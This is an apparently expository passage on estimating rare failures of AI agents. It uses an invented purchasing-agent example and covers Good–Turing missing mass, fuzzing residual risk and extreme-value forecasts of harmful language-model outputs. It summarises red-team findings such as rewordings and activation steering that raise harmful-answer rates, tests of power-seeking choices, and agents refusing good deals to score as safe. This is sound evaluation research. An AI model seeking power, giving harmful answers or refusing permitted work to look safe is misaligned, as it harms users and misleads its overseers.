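Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions would make a system fail, instead of relying on people's ideas. A good system fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used failures from earlier in the system's training, when it was less reliable. Their software then drew a batch of conditions, tested the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the system failed.

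The search typically found a fall for the humanoid after 33 attempts, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For a simulated racing car, the search took 5 attempts instead of 1,000. The researchers also used the predictions to sample risky conditions more often, then applied importance weights to correct for the oversampling. They needed 15,000 tests instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

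The search depends on the finished system failing in similar ways to its earlier versions. The researchers also tried a simpler method that only repeats the conditions that caused failures during training. It found no failures in one of the five humanoids, because that humanoid had learned to handle those conditions but could still fall in others.

These experiments varied race tracks and starting poses, but an evaluator could use the same method for sellers. With the assumed numbers, an evaluator who tests only strongly spiteful sellers can expect a failure within two or three deals. An evaluator who draws sellers from the inferred prior needs about 100 deals on average to find a first failure of any kind, and about 2,500 to find one with a strongly spiteful seller.

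The fastest search would always use whichever seller is most likely to make the agent fail, so it would keep finding the same weakness. Uesato and colleagues draw a new batch each time, partly for variety. Their search also stays within the system's training distribution, so it finds rare failures sooner but can't find kinds of counterpart that the prior leaves out.

#### The worst case near a learned goal

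In *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019) start with a goal inferred from behaviour and look for the smallest error in it that could cause a failure. Their example is a self-driving car that has learned a reward function for human drivers, based on features such as speed and distance from other cars. The car changes lanes because the learned reward implies that the driver next to it will avoid a collision. The method allows the driver's true reward to differ from the learned one by up to δ and searches for driver behaviour within that limit that makes the lane change unsafe. A large enough δ can usually produce a failure, so the useful result is the smallest δ that causes one.

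Suppose the evaluator of a purchasing agent has inferred that a seller is self-interested. At a price of $75, the seller gains $15 and the company gains $25. For $1 of extra work, the seller could add a clause that costs the company $30, and the agent would overlook it. According to the learned goal, the seller has no reason to add the clause because it would gain $14 instead of $15. But if the true value of each option can differ from the learned value by just over 50 cents, the seller may prefer to add it, and the company would then lose $5 on the deal. The evaluator can report that the agent is safe with this seller only if the learned values are accurate to within 50 cents.

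This requires a credible bound, though not a count of the spiteful sellers. Inferred goals can be far from the true ones, and Sadigh and colleagues propose experiments with people to estimate the error.

The bound also determines which sellers the search can include. A seller with α = −0.8 values the $75 deal at −$5 instead of $15, a difference of $20. A bound of a few dollars would exclude this seller, but a bound of $20 would allow almost any behaviour in a deal of this size.

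#### Minimax and robust priors

A *minimax* approach chooses the prior under which the system does worst. For a finished agent, that prior puts all its weight on the kind of counterpart with the highest failure rate. The purchasing agent would get a failure rate of 40% even if only one seller in a billion were strongly spiteful.

A *distributionally robust* approach restricts the search to priors that are close to the inferred one. Suppose the evaluator allows up to 2% of the probability to move from any kind of seller to any other. The worst change replaces cooperative sellers with strongly spiteful ones, which gives

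0.00985 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.01785

The evaluator can then say that the failure rate is at most 1.8% if the inferred shares are wrong by no more than that. This would cover the earlier example in which 2% of sellers are strongly spiteful. But someone still has to justify the 2%, and the records that produced the inferred shares may contain too few spiteful sellers to help.

The choice of distance matters too. In *FormulaZero*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) built a robust planner for racing cars using a distance based on ratios of probabilities. Such a distance is infinite whenever a probability changes from zero to a positive value. A purchasing company that used it could allow for strongly spiteful sellers being more common than its records suggest, but not for a kind of seller with zero probability under the inferred prior.

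### The tester's prior and the agent's prior

An agent that deals with strangers often has its own prior about their goals. The purchasing agent may treat most sellers as honest because of its training or because its instructions describe them as long-standing partners. This prior affects how the agent treats the sellers it meets in the test, which are chosen according to the tester's prior. If the two priors are the same, the test will leave out the sellers the agent is unprepared for.

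#### Widening the range of drivers

*Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) shows this with a simulated car that had one kilometre to move from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway. Its planner modelled the other drivers' traits, such as preferred speed and following distance, as lying between a timid and an aggressive extreme. The researchers left this model unchanged and scaled the range of the simulated drivers' actual traits by factors from 0.2 to 2. At a factor of 2, the gap that drivers wanted to keep from the car ahead ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, instead of from 1 to 2.

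The car lost almost no performance when the real range was narrower than the planner assumed, but it did considerably worse when the range was wider. More varied traffic is harder for any planner, but the car also fell further behind a planner that knew every driver's traits. A tester who drew drivers only from the planner's assumed range would not have seen this. Sunberg and Kochenderfer conclude that a planner's prior should be wider than the expected range, and this seems sensible for testers too.

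The simulated drivers in their test always braked in time to avoid a crash, so widening the range of the drivers' traits could not have produced one who causes a collision. The researchers counted hard braking and very slow driving as unsafe.

#### First moves with lasting effects

A prior can affect an agent's results even if the agent soon learns whom it is facing. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) tested this with an agent that played each of 78 simple two-player games repeatedly. In each match, the agent had a list of ten possible opponent types, always including the true one. The paper compared ten ways of setting the initial probabilities of the types.

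The agent often identified its opponent within three to five rounds, and usually within 20, but the initial probabilities could still significantly change its payoffs in matches of 100 to 10,000 rounds. These probabilities influenced the agent's first moves, the opponent reacted to those moves, and the match then took a different course. A prior that favoured opponents with whom the agent could earn a lot gave it consistently higher payoffs than equal probabilities did, while one that favoured a random half of the types made no consistent difference.

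If the purchasing company changes its agent's instructions, earlier results may therefore no longer hold, even if the test sellers stay the same. An agent that expects honest sellers may open with a generous offer, which may lead a seller to hold out for more throughout the negotiation. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a seller's true type is missing from the agent's list, which is the greater worry with unfamiliar sellers.

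#### Training for the worst mix of partners

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, varied the prior over partners during training. One agent practised with all partners equally often. For a second agent, software kept shifting the mix towards the partners with whom it scored lowest. For a third, the software favoured partners with whom the agent had the highest regret, the gap between its score and that of the best response. The researchers then tested the agents with new partners in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma and a cooking game.

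| Game | Training mix | Average score | Worst score | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Equal | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| | Lowest scores | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| | Highest regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Cooking | Equal | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| | Lowest scores | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| | Highest regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |

In the cooking game, both alternatives beat equal weighting on every measure, but the training mix may not be the only reason. The agent trained on its lowest-scoring partners averaged 266.9 with the training partners, compared with 209.7 for equal weighting, which should have been best on this measure. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mix also made learning easier.

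The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the danger of focusing on the worst case. The lowest scores came from a partner who always defects, so the second agent practised only with that partner and never learned what to do with one who cooperates. It had the highest average and minimum scores, but also the highest regret. An evaluator could therefore rank the same agents differently on the same test partners, depending on which measure they used.

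The theory behind the method guarantees a minimum score only if each real partner is similar to some training partner. If two partners' action probabilities differ by less than ε in total, then Villin and colleagues prove that an agent's scores with them differ by less than

ε × T² × (largest reward per round) / 2

where T is the number of rounds. The test partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma were within ε = 0.5 of the training partners. With three rounds and a largest reward of 5, the formula allows a difference of up to 11.25 points in a game where the maximum is 15. The guarantee was almost empty, although the agent's worst score didn't in fact fall. A negotiation with dozens of messages would make the formula even less useful, since the allowed difference grows with the square of the length.

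#### Robustness to unfamiliar opponents

In Sinha and colleagues' races, a car estimated which of ten known types its opponent was, then chose manoeuvres that would still work if that estimate was somewhat wrong. A car with fixed estimates won 59.3% of races when it allowed for the least error and 49.8% when it allowed for the most. A car that updated its estimates during the race won about 59% at both settings.

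The researchers also added two hand-written opponents from outside the known types. With updating, the more cautious car won 71.7% of its races against the first and 73.9% against the second, compared with 68.3% and 58.9% for the less cautious car. The difference is convincing only for the second opponent, and two opponents are too few to show that this kind of caution generally helps against strangers. The choice of opponents could also matter more than any setting, since the win rate against a deliberately weaker set was 84.8%.

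### For and against sampling from an inferred prior

A company deciding whether to release its agent needs a forecast. Suppose each failure costs $20 on average. At the failure rate under the inferred prior, failures in a million deals would cost the company about $197,000. Weighting the four kinds equally would give $2.3 million, which is useless for budgeting unless the four kinds are equally common in the market. Realistic proportions also show where failures are most common.

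An inferred prior also guards against excessive caution. In *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2021) argue that a standard method for proving safety is too conservative for self-driving cars because it assumes that people will do the worst possible thing. They used a model of human behaviour to adjust the method's caution, and report that on real driving data this made it less conservative but no worse at verifying safety. A purchasing agent that treated every seller as strongly spiteful might never sign a bad contract, but it would also turn down good offers from the 99.9% who are not.

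One objection to the inferred prior is that it almost never produces the rare sellers with whom the agent does worst. This is easy to fix for kinds that the evaluator can already simulate. Suppose the evaluator draws 90% of the sellers from the inferred prior and the other 10% evenly from α = −1 to 1. The probability of a strongly spiteful seller is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.0209

The evaluator now needs 142 draws instead of 2,995 for a 95% chance of meeting one. Every seller is still at least 90% as likely to be drawn as under the inferred prior, so no weight can exceed 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, and the forecast needs at most about 11% more deals for the same precision. Villin and colleagues used a similar safeguard when training on the cooking game, where they always made 5% of the draws at random, however strongly the software favoured particular partners. Unless tests are extremely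 expensive, there is little reason to sample from an inferred prior alone.

The inferred shares may also be wrong. The company can handle this by keeping the failure rate for each kind of seller separate and recalculating the total for other shares. Each additional percentage point of strongly spiteful sellers raises the purchasing agent's failure rate by about 0.39 points. If the company can't tell whether such sellers make up 0.1% or 2% of the market, it can report a range of 0.99% to 1.7%. This works only if the test included enough strongly spiteful sellers to measure the agent's 40% failure rate against them accurately, which is another reason to add extra ones.

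Counterparts outside the support are a harder problem. Drawing some values of α evenly adds more spiteful sellers, but it doesn't add a seller who uses an unfamiliar tactic unrelated to α. Failure search and robust priors share this limitation because they choose among counterparts that the evaluator can already generate. Hand-picked cases can go beyond the records, but only to counterparts that somebody can imagine. A long run of tests without a failure limits the failure rate only for counterparts drawn from the same prior. Combining methods helps because they are unlikely to miss all the same counterparts, but it doesn't provide a probability for the counterparts they all miss.

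Finally, the frequency of a tactic in past records may not predict its future frequency, because sellers can copy what works. Suppose a simulated spiteful seller discovers a clause that costs the company $30. If adding it costs the seller $1, self-interested sellers have no reason to use it, and the failure will probably stay as rare as spiteful sellers. If the clause earns the seller $5, every self-interested seller has a reason to adopt it once they learn of it. The evaluator should check who else could profit from each failure before dismissing it as rare.

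## Estimating what the tests have missed

Suppose the company draws 300 sellers independently from its goal prior, and the agent negotiates once with each and never fails. The agent's true failure rate is probably still above zero, but the result limits how high it can plausibly be.

### A test without failures

If the agent fails in each deal with probability p, it gets through 300 independent deals without failing with probability (1 − p)^300. The evaluator looks for the failure rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

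(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

An evaluator needs at least 299 harmless answers in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that a model's harm rate is no more than about 1%. A model with a harm rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of producing that result, and a model with a higher rate would have even less. For n tests, the upper bound is the harm rate p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits the formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests.

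With its assumed failure rate of just under 1%, the purchasing agent would get through 300 deals without a failure about one time in 20. One failure would raise the upper bound on its failure rate to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%.

Another formula, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance that the next deal fails after n successes and no failures at 1/(n + 2), which is 0.33% after 300 successes. It assumes that every failure rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand. Because the result is a single best estimate, a company that wants a cautious figure should use the upper bound instead.

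The formula must count only independent tests. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which checks an automated evaluator for false alarms, found none in 20 components, giving an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Dividing the same components into 54 finer units would have lowered the bound to 5.4% without any new data, but the paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components. Similarly, if the agent negotiates three times with each of 100 sellers and each seller behaves the same way every time, the bound is 3%, not 1%.

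A clean result is much weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones. Kaur compares the probability of a clean result under two harm rates, one half the other. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

Choosing tests that target a specific failure can help more than running a larger number of tests. Suppose the company tries to repair the agent and wants to know whether its failure rate with strongly spiteful sellers has fallen from 40% to 4%. Seven deals in a row with such sellers and no failures are 27 times as likely at a 4% failure rate as at 40%. If sellers were instead drawn from the inferred prior, where one in 1,000 is strongly spiteful, the evaluator would need about 9,100 deals without a failure of this kind for similarly strong evidence.

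### The chance of meeting a new kind

The rule of three ignores how varied the sellers were. Suppose the evaluator sorts the 300 sellers into kinds, for example by clustering their behaviour, and finds that six kinds appeared exactly once. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next seller is of a kind not yet seen. The *Good–Turing estimate* of it is

(kinds seen exactly once) / (number of draws) = 6 / 300 = 2%

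According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published the method in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

To see why it works, we can leave out each of the 300 sellers in turn and check whether its kind appears among the other 299. For six sellers it doesn't, so an evaluator who had already met the other sellers would have found a new kind in six cases out of 300.

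The algebra gives the same answer. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n draws with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n leaves p × (1 − p)^(n−1), which is almost equal to p × (1 − p)^n, the kind's average contribution to the missing mass. Summing over all kinds shows that the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n, estimates the missing mass. The evaluator doesn't need to know how many kinds exist or how common they are.

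The estimate is right on average but can be wrong in any one test. In the purchasing example, 74% of tests with 300 draws from the inferred prior include no strongly spiteful seller. The other three kinds almost certainly appear several times each, so the estimate is zero, although the true missing mass is 0.1%. In 22% of tests, exactly one strongly spiteful seller appears. The estimate is then 0.33%, but the true missing mass is zero because the evaluator has seen every kind. Over many tests, both the estimate and the true missing mass average 0.074%.

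*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any distribution. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n)

of the true missing mass. For 300 draws this is about 30 percentage points, so an estimate of 2% guarantees only that the missing mass is below 32%. Getting the margin down to one point would take about 257,000 draws. The typical error is much smaller than this worst case. If the number of kinds seen once varies like an ordinary random count, six of them suggest an error of about one percentage point.

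### Software testing as species discovery

Software testers borrowed these methods from ecology. A *fuzzer* is a program that looks for faults in other software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares a fuzzer to a biologist collecting insects in a rainforest. Each input is a specimen, and its species is whatever the tester wants to count, such as the path the input takes through the code. The *residual risk* is the chance that the next input exposes a fault when no input has exposed one yet. If the tester counts any input that exposes a fault as a new species, the residual risk can't exceed the chance that the next input belongs to a new species.

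In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer called AFL tested an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had taken 447 paths exactly once, which gives an estimated missing mass of 7 in a million. After a day, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million, and the fuzzer had found no crashes.

If the inputs had been independent, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 5 in 100 million for the crash rate after 12 hours, far below 7 in a million. The Good–Turing figure is more useful as an estimate of how much behaviour remains unobserved. A company whose tests found no failures could use it to estimate how often its agent will meet kinds of seller it has never faced.

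Ecologists also estimate how many species remain. One formula, by the statistician Anne Chao, is

total ≈ species seen + (species seen once)² / (2 × species seen twice)

After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them exactly twice, so the estimated total was about 6,400. After a day the estimate had dropped to about 5,200, but by the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths. Böhme recommends treating such estimates as lower bounds when many species may be in hard-to-reach places. For example, a global survey of rainforests that left out Madagascar would miss many species that live nowhere else.

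One input can also reveal many new things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program with a rarely used branch that contains about a thousand blocks of code. When the hundredth input reaches this branch, the number of blocks seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The older method divides this number by the 100 inputs, which gives a "probability" of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one block seen once. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the older method's.

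The same correction matters for sellers. Suppose the evaluator records separate behaviours, such as threats, deadlines and penalty clauses, and six of them appear only once. The estimated chance that the next seller does something new is 6/300, or 2%, if six different sellers showed those behaviours, but 1/300, or 0.33%, if one unusual seller showed all six.

### When the search learns from its finds

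These estimates assume that every draw comes from the same distribution. Many fuzzers break this assumption by design. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and generates variations of it, which raises the chance of reaching nearby code. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error *adaptive bias*. They found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk, and that an engineer who relied on them might stop testing orders of magnitude too early.

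Researchers have not yet found a good correction. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators designed for adaptive fuzzers. One uses only what the fuzzer has found since it last saved an input, and its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs. The other two make a separate estimate for each saved input and combine them. Their estimates were too high by factors of about 70 and 30 on average. For one program, the worse of these two had an average error of 4.6, even though it was estimating a probability, which can't exceed 1.

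*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, February 2026) describes a plan to test a simpler proposal, which is to wait until the number of species seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. By then, according to the proposal, the feedback has little effect. The researchers will compare adaptive fuzzers with purely random ones, using artificial programs for which they know the true total. They had no results when they published the plan.

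When an evaluator searches for sellers likely to make the agent fail, each failure changes which sellers the search tries next, so the sample represents neither the market nor any other fixed distribution. Importance weights can correct for oversampling if the evaluator knows the probability of every draw, but those probabilities may be unavailable if the search rewrites its own seller generator. A simpler solution is to finish the search, choose a fixed distribution of sellers, and draw a new sample from it for the estimates. The evaluator can still report the failures the search found.

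Repairing the agent between tests is another kind of adaptation. Suppose the agent's failure rate is exactly 1% and none of the developers' repairs has any effect. About one in 20 batches of 300 deals will have no failures. If the developers repair the agent after each failed batch and try up to 20 batches, they have a 63% chance of getting one with no failures. Reporting that batch alone would make the repairs look successful. The company should decide in advance how many final tests it will run, use new sellers for them, and report all the results.

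### Forecasting the worst cases

A company might test 1,000 deals and then let its agent make a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap with *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The method works on queries, the texts users send to a language model.

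1. For each test query, the researchers estimate the *elicitation probability*, which is the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a harmless answer once may still produce a harmful one every thousandth time.
2. They convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel, the points lie close to a straight line.
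4. They extend the line to estimate the score that only one query in 10,000 or 100,000 would exceed.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The value of −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On a straight line, the value falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, to 3.07 and then 2.05. The forecast probabilities are therefore at least 4.6% for one query in 10,000 and at least 13% for one in 100,000.

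Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were very large, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The lower rate is encouraging for safety, since a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

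Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which software can calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled answers repeatedly and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

They also forecast how often a model would choose options such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions, depending on the developer's instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 in the cases that matter most, where none of the tested instructions had made the model choose the bad option more than half the time.

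Jones and colleagues say they studied only the increase in the number of queries, not shifts between test and deployment queries. They hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but note that adversaries may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. The line also depends on only ten queries, so a different sample can produce a noticeably different forecast.

#### Estimating the probability for each query

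Measuring a small elicitation probability by brute force takes thousands of answers per query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce this number by changing the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this unsafe version and use importance weights to correct for the change. Their estimates matched brute-force estimates but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

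The experiments also show how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Wording also mattered. Phi-4's estimated probability of answering one question harmfully was 5 in a trillion, but it was 1.5 in a thousand for a rewording with much the same meaning.

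To forecast the worst case among n new queries, Angell and colleagues estimate the share F of queries whose probability is at or below some threshold. The chance that at least one new query exceeds the threshold is then 1 − F^n. They tested this on 7,725 queries, made by rewording 309 requests 25 times each. Forecasts based on 30% of the queries were accurate for the other 70%. But if the queries were split individually, as the paper's description suggests, nearly every request had versions in both parts. The second part was also only 2.3 times as large as the first. Forecasting for new requests, or for a deployment a thousand times larger, would be much harder.

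### From queries to counterparts

Unlike a query, which is a fixed text, a seller reacts to what the agent does. To apply these methods to the purchasing agent, an evaluator would have to repeat the whole negotiation with a given seller to estimate the probability that the agent fails, averaged over the random choices of both sides. If the failure rate is around 1%, even a rough estimate to within half a percentage point takes about 400 negotiations per seller, so 1,000 sellers would require 400,000.

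The shortcuts are also harder to use. Software can calculate the probability of one harmful sentence directly, but an agent can reach the same bad contract through countless conversations. Angell and colleagues propose extending their method to conversations by adding a simulated user and multiplying the weights from all the model's turns. The resulting weights can be very uneven. If each of an agent's ten turns has a weight of 1.5, the conversation's weight is about 58, and a few such conversations can dominate the estimate. The forecast also depends on how realistically the simulated user reacts.

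Sellers may not be independent either. Suppose 300 sellers each use one of ten negotiating programs, and every copy of a program behaves alike. A test with no failures is then closer to ten independent tests than to 300, and the upper bound on the share of programs that make the agent fail is 26%.

Extreme-value forecasts are reliable only if the tail continues smoothly, and a change in a seller's goal can make the failure probability jump. With the assumed numbers, the agent fails 5% of the time with mildly spiteful sellers and 40% of the time with strongly spiteful ones. A sample of 300 sellers will usually contain about 15 mildly spiteful sellers and no strongly spiteful ones. The ten highest failure probabilities would then all be 5%, leaving no slope to extrapolate. A group of 10,000 sellers will almost certainly include one at 40%, but from this sample the evaluator might reasonably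 forecast that the worst would be at 5%.

The evaluator also has to count policies as well as goals, because a small missing mass for goals says nothing about unfamiliar tactics.

### What counts as a kind

The missing mass can take almost any value, depending on how the evaluator sorts the sellers. If every distinct transcript counts as a separate kind, each of the 300 sellers is the only one of its kind and the estimate is 100%. If the only kinds are "spiteful" and "not spiteful", the estimate will probably be zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses the Good–Turing estimate to judge how much a language model's samples leave out, groups items by wording. Two paraphrases therefore count as different kinds, which raises the estimate, so the paper treats its figures as upper bounds.

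Broad kinds cause the more dangerous error. Suppose the evaluator has a kind called "haggles over price", and a new seller haggles over price while hiding a costly clause in the delivery terms. The test has already covered that kind, so the missing mass doesn't include this seller. Böhme's argument that the residual risk is no greater than the missing mass holds only if the tester gives failing cases a kind of their own. In software, this requires tools that recognise the fault, and in purchasing it requires someone to notice that the clause is harmful.

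Even a well-chosen kind needs more than one test. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to kinds that have appeared too few times for a reliable judgement. Suppose that among the 300 sellers, six kinds appeared once, three appeared twice and two appeared three times. The standard Good–Turing formulas estimate the probability that the next seller belongs to a kind seen fewer than three times as

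(1 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 2) / 300 = 6%

This is three times the missing mass. One successful deal with a kind of seller is weak evidence if the agent fails in 40% of deals with that kind, so the 6% may be more useful.

### A small missing mass in a different market

Suppose the tests are large enough to bring the missing mass under the goal prior down to 0.1%. After release, a fifth of the sellers use new software with tactics that the prior could never have produced. The chance that the next real seller is of an unseen kind is

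0.20 + 0.80 × 0.001 ≈ 20%

Simulating a million more sellers would push the 0.1% towards zero and leave the 20% unchanged. The original estimate was correct for the goal prior, which gave the new kind a probability of zero. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes the same limit for a phone app with a fault that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find the fault, and its estimate of the residual risk doesn't include it.

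The rule of three has the same limitation. If a share s of real sellers falls outside the prior and nothing is known about how the agent copes with them, the upper bound on the overall failure rate after 300 clean deals is

s + (1 − s) × 0.01

If s, the share of real sellers outside the prior, is 20%, the upper bound on the failure rate is 20.8% instead of 1%. To claim a failure rate below 2%, the company would have to show that s is no more than about 1%, which it cannot do with simulated deals, however many it runs.

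The company could estimate an upper limit for s, the share of real sellers of kinds the simulation cannot produce, by running a limited trial in which a person approves each contract. If all of 300 independently chosen sellers are of kinds the simulation can produce, the rule of three puts s below about 1% with 95% confidence. The 300 clean simulated deals put the agent's failure rate with those kinds of sellers below about 1%, also with 95% confidence. Together, these limits put the overall failure rate below about 2% with at least 90% confidence. The calculation assumes that simulated sellers of each kind are as difficult for the agent as real ones, and that the trial's sellers represent those the agent will meet later. Once sellers begin adapting to the agent, the company needs a new sample.

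## How to report coverage

Suppose the purchasing company publishes only one sentence about its tests, saying that the agent completed 300 negotiations with 100% coverage and no failures. That would be true if every seller was cooperative and the evaluator had declared a range for α of only 0 to 1. It would also be true if the evaluator had built 100 sellers and had the agent negotiate with each three times. A customer reading the sentence couldn't tell either test from a much more demanding one.

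For readers to be able to check a coverage report, it must give them enough information to repeat the main calculations and replace any assumption they disagree with. Like any evaluation report, it should identify the system and define failure. It also needs nine other items.

1. The goals the evaluator declared, and what the evaluator left out. Otherwise readers will take full coverage of α to mean full coverage of sellers.
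2. The goal prior and its source. A failure rate of 1% is a forecast if the shares of sellers come from the market, but not if the evaluator spread the sellers evenly.
3. How the goals became counterparts, with the results of any check on their behaviour. Readers will assume that a seller labelled "spiteful" acted spitefully. In the earlier example, half of them didn't, which halved the measured failure rate.
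4. The number of goals drawn, separately from the number of negotiations, so that 300 negotiations with 100 sellers don't pass for 300 independent tests.
5. The coverage measure, with its radius, bins or clusters. A customer comparing two products could otherwise mistake a larger radius for a broader test.
6. Failures for each kind of counterpart. An overall rate of 1% can include a rate of 40% with strongly spiteful sellers, and an interquartile mean can leave such failures out entirely.
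7. The overall result under at least one other prior. Given only one result, readers will treat the failure rate as a fact about the agent, when it also depends on the mix of sellers.
8. The estimated missing mass, and the rule for sorting counterparts into kinds. A large number of tests can otherwise look like proof that nothing new remains to be found.
9. A comparison with real counterparts, or a plain statement that nobody has made one. Without it, readers may assume that the simulated sellers bargain as real ones do.

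### The purchasing agent's report

The table fills in these items for the purchasing agent, again with invented numbers. The sellers come from the mixed prior described earlier.

| Item | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Failure | Signing a deal that leaves the company worse off than no deal |
| Goals | α from −1 to 1, one seller at a time, price and delivery terms |
| Left out | Colluding sellers, AI sellers, sellers who behave well until a large order |
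| Prior | 90% from the company's records of human sellers, 10% spread evenly |
| From goal to seller | Prompted language model; sellers with α = −0.8 refused a $73 offer 91 times out of 100 |
| Draws | 3,000 sellers, one negotiation each |
| Coverage | 100% of the α range at a radius of 0.1 |
| Failures, cooperative sellers | 0 of 825 |
| Failures, self-interested sellers | 19 of 1,890 |
| Failures, mildly spiteful sellers | 11 of 222 |
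| Failures, strongly spiteful sellers | 25 of 63 |
| Failure rate, mix in the records | 0.99% (95% interval: 0.6% to 1.3%) |
| Failure rate if 2% are strongly spiteful | 1.7% |
| Missing mass | 9 sellers were alone in their cluster, so 9 / 3,000 = 0.3% |
| Comparison with real sellers | Simulated sellers appear in 42 of 50 clusters of recorded negotiations; the other eight contain 7% of the records |

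Readers can recalculate the failure rate for any mix of these four kinds of seller. For example, a customer would get 2.9% if it assumed that 5% of sellers in its market are strongly spiteful and the other kinds keep their relative proportions. The raw rate of 55 failures in 3,000 negotiations, or 1.8%, doesn't predict the failure rate in either market because the evaluator deliberately added spiteful sellers.

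The missing mass and the comparison with real sellers measure different things. The missing mass of 0.3% is the estimated chance that one more simulated seller would behave in a new way. The comparison shows that 7% of the recorded negotiations belong to clusters that no simulated seller reached. If the company knows nothing about how its agent handles sellers like these, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1.3% to about 8%. The 100% figure for α does not reflect this gap.

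The confidence interval also needs a label identifying which failure rate it covers. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in its publication AI 800-3. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. For the purchasing agent, these correspond to the failure rate with the sellers in the test and the failure rate with further sellers from the same prior.

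Suppose the agent negotiates 1,000 times with each of ten sellers, always failing with one and never with the others. Its failure rate with these ten is 10%, with almost no uncertainty. But failing with one seller in ten is consistent with failing with anywhere from 0.3% to 45% of sellers under the prior, and more negotiations with the same ten would not narrow that range.

### What evaluators report now

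Many evaluators leave out much simpler information. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 40 benchmarks that test whether AI agents behave safely, along with five related resources. At least one basic fact, such as the number of tasks or tools, was missing from 26 of the 45 entries.

They also found that counting benchmarks exaggerates how thoroughly researchers have tested a risk. Of the 40 benchmarks, nine mainly concern risks from interactions between agents, the largest number for any category. But all nine run in sandboxes with a restricted set of tools, and none tests how one agent's error spreads through a system in real use. Six of the nine measure safety but not usefulness. A purchasing agent that refused every deal would get a perfect score on such a measure, so the company should also report how many good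 deals its agent turned down.

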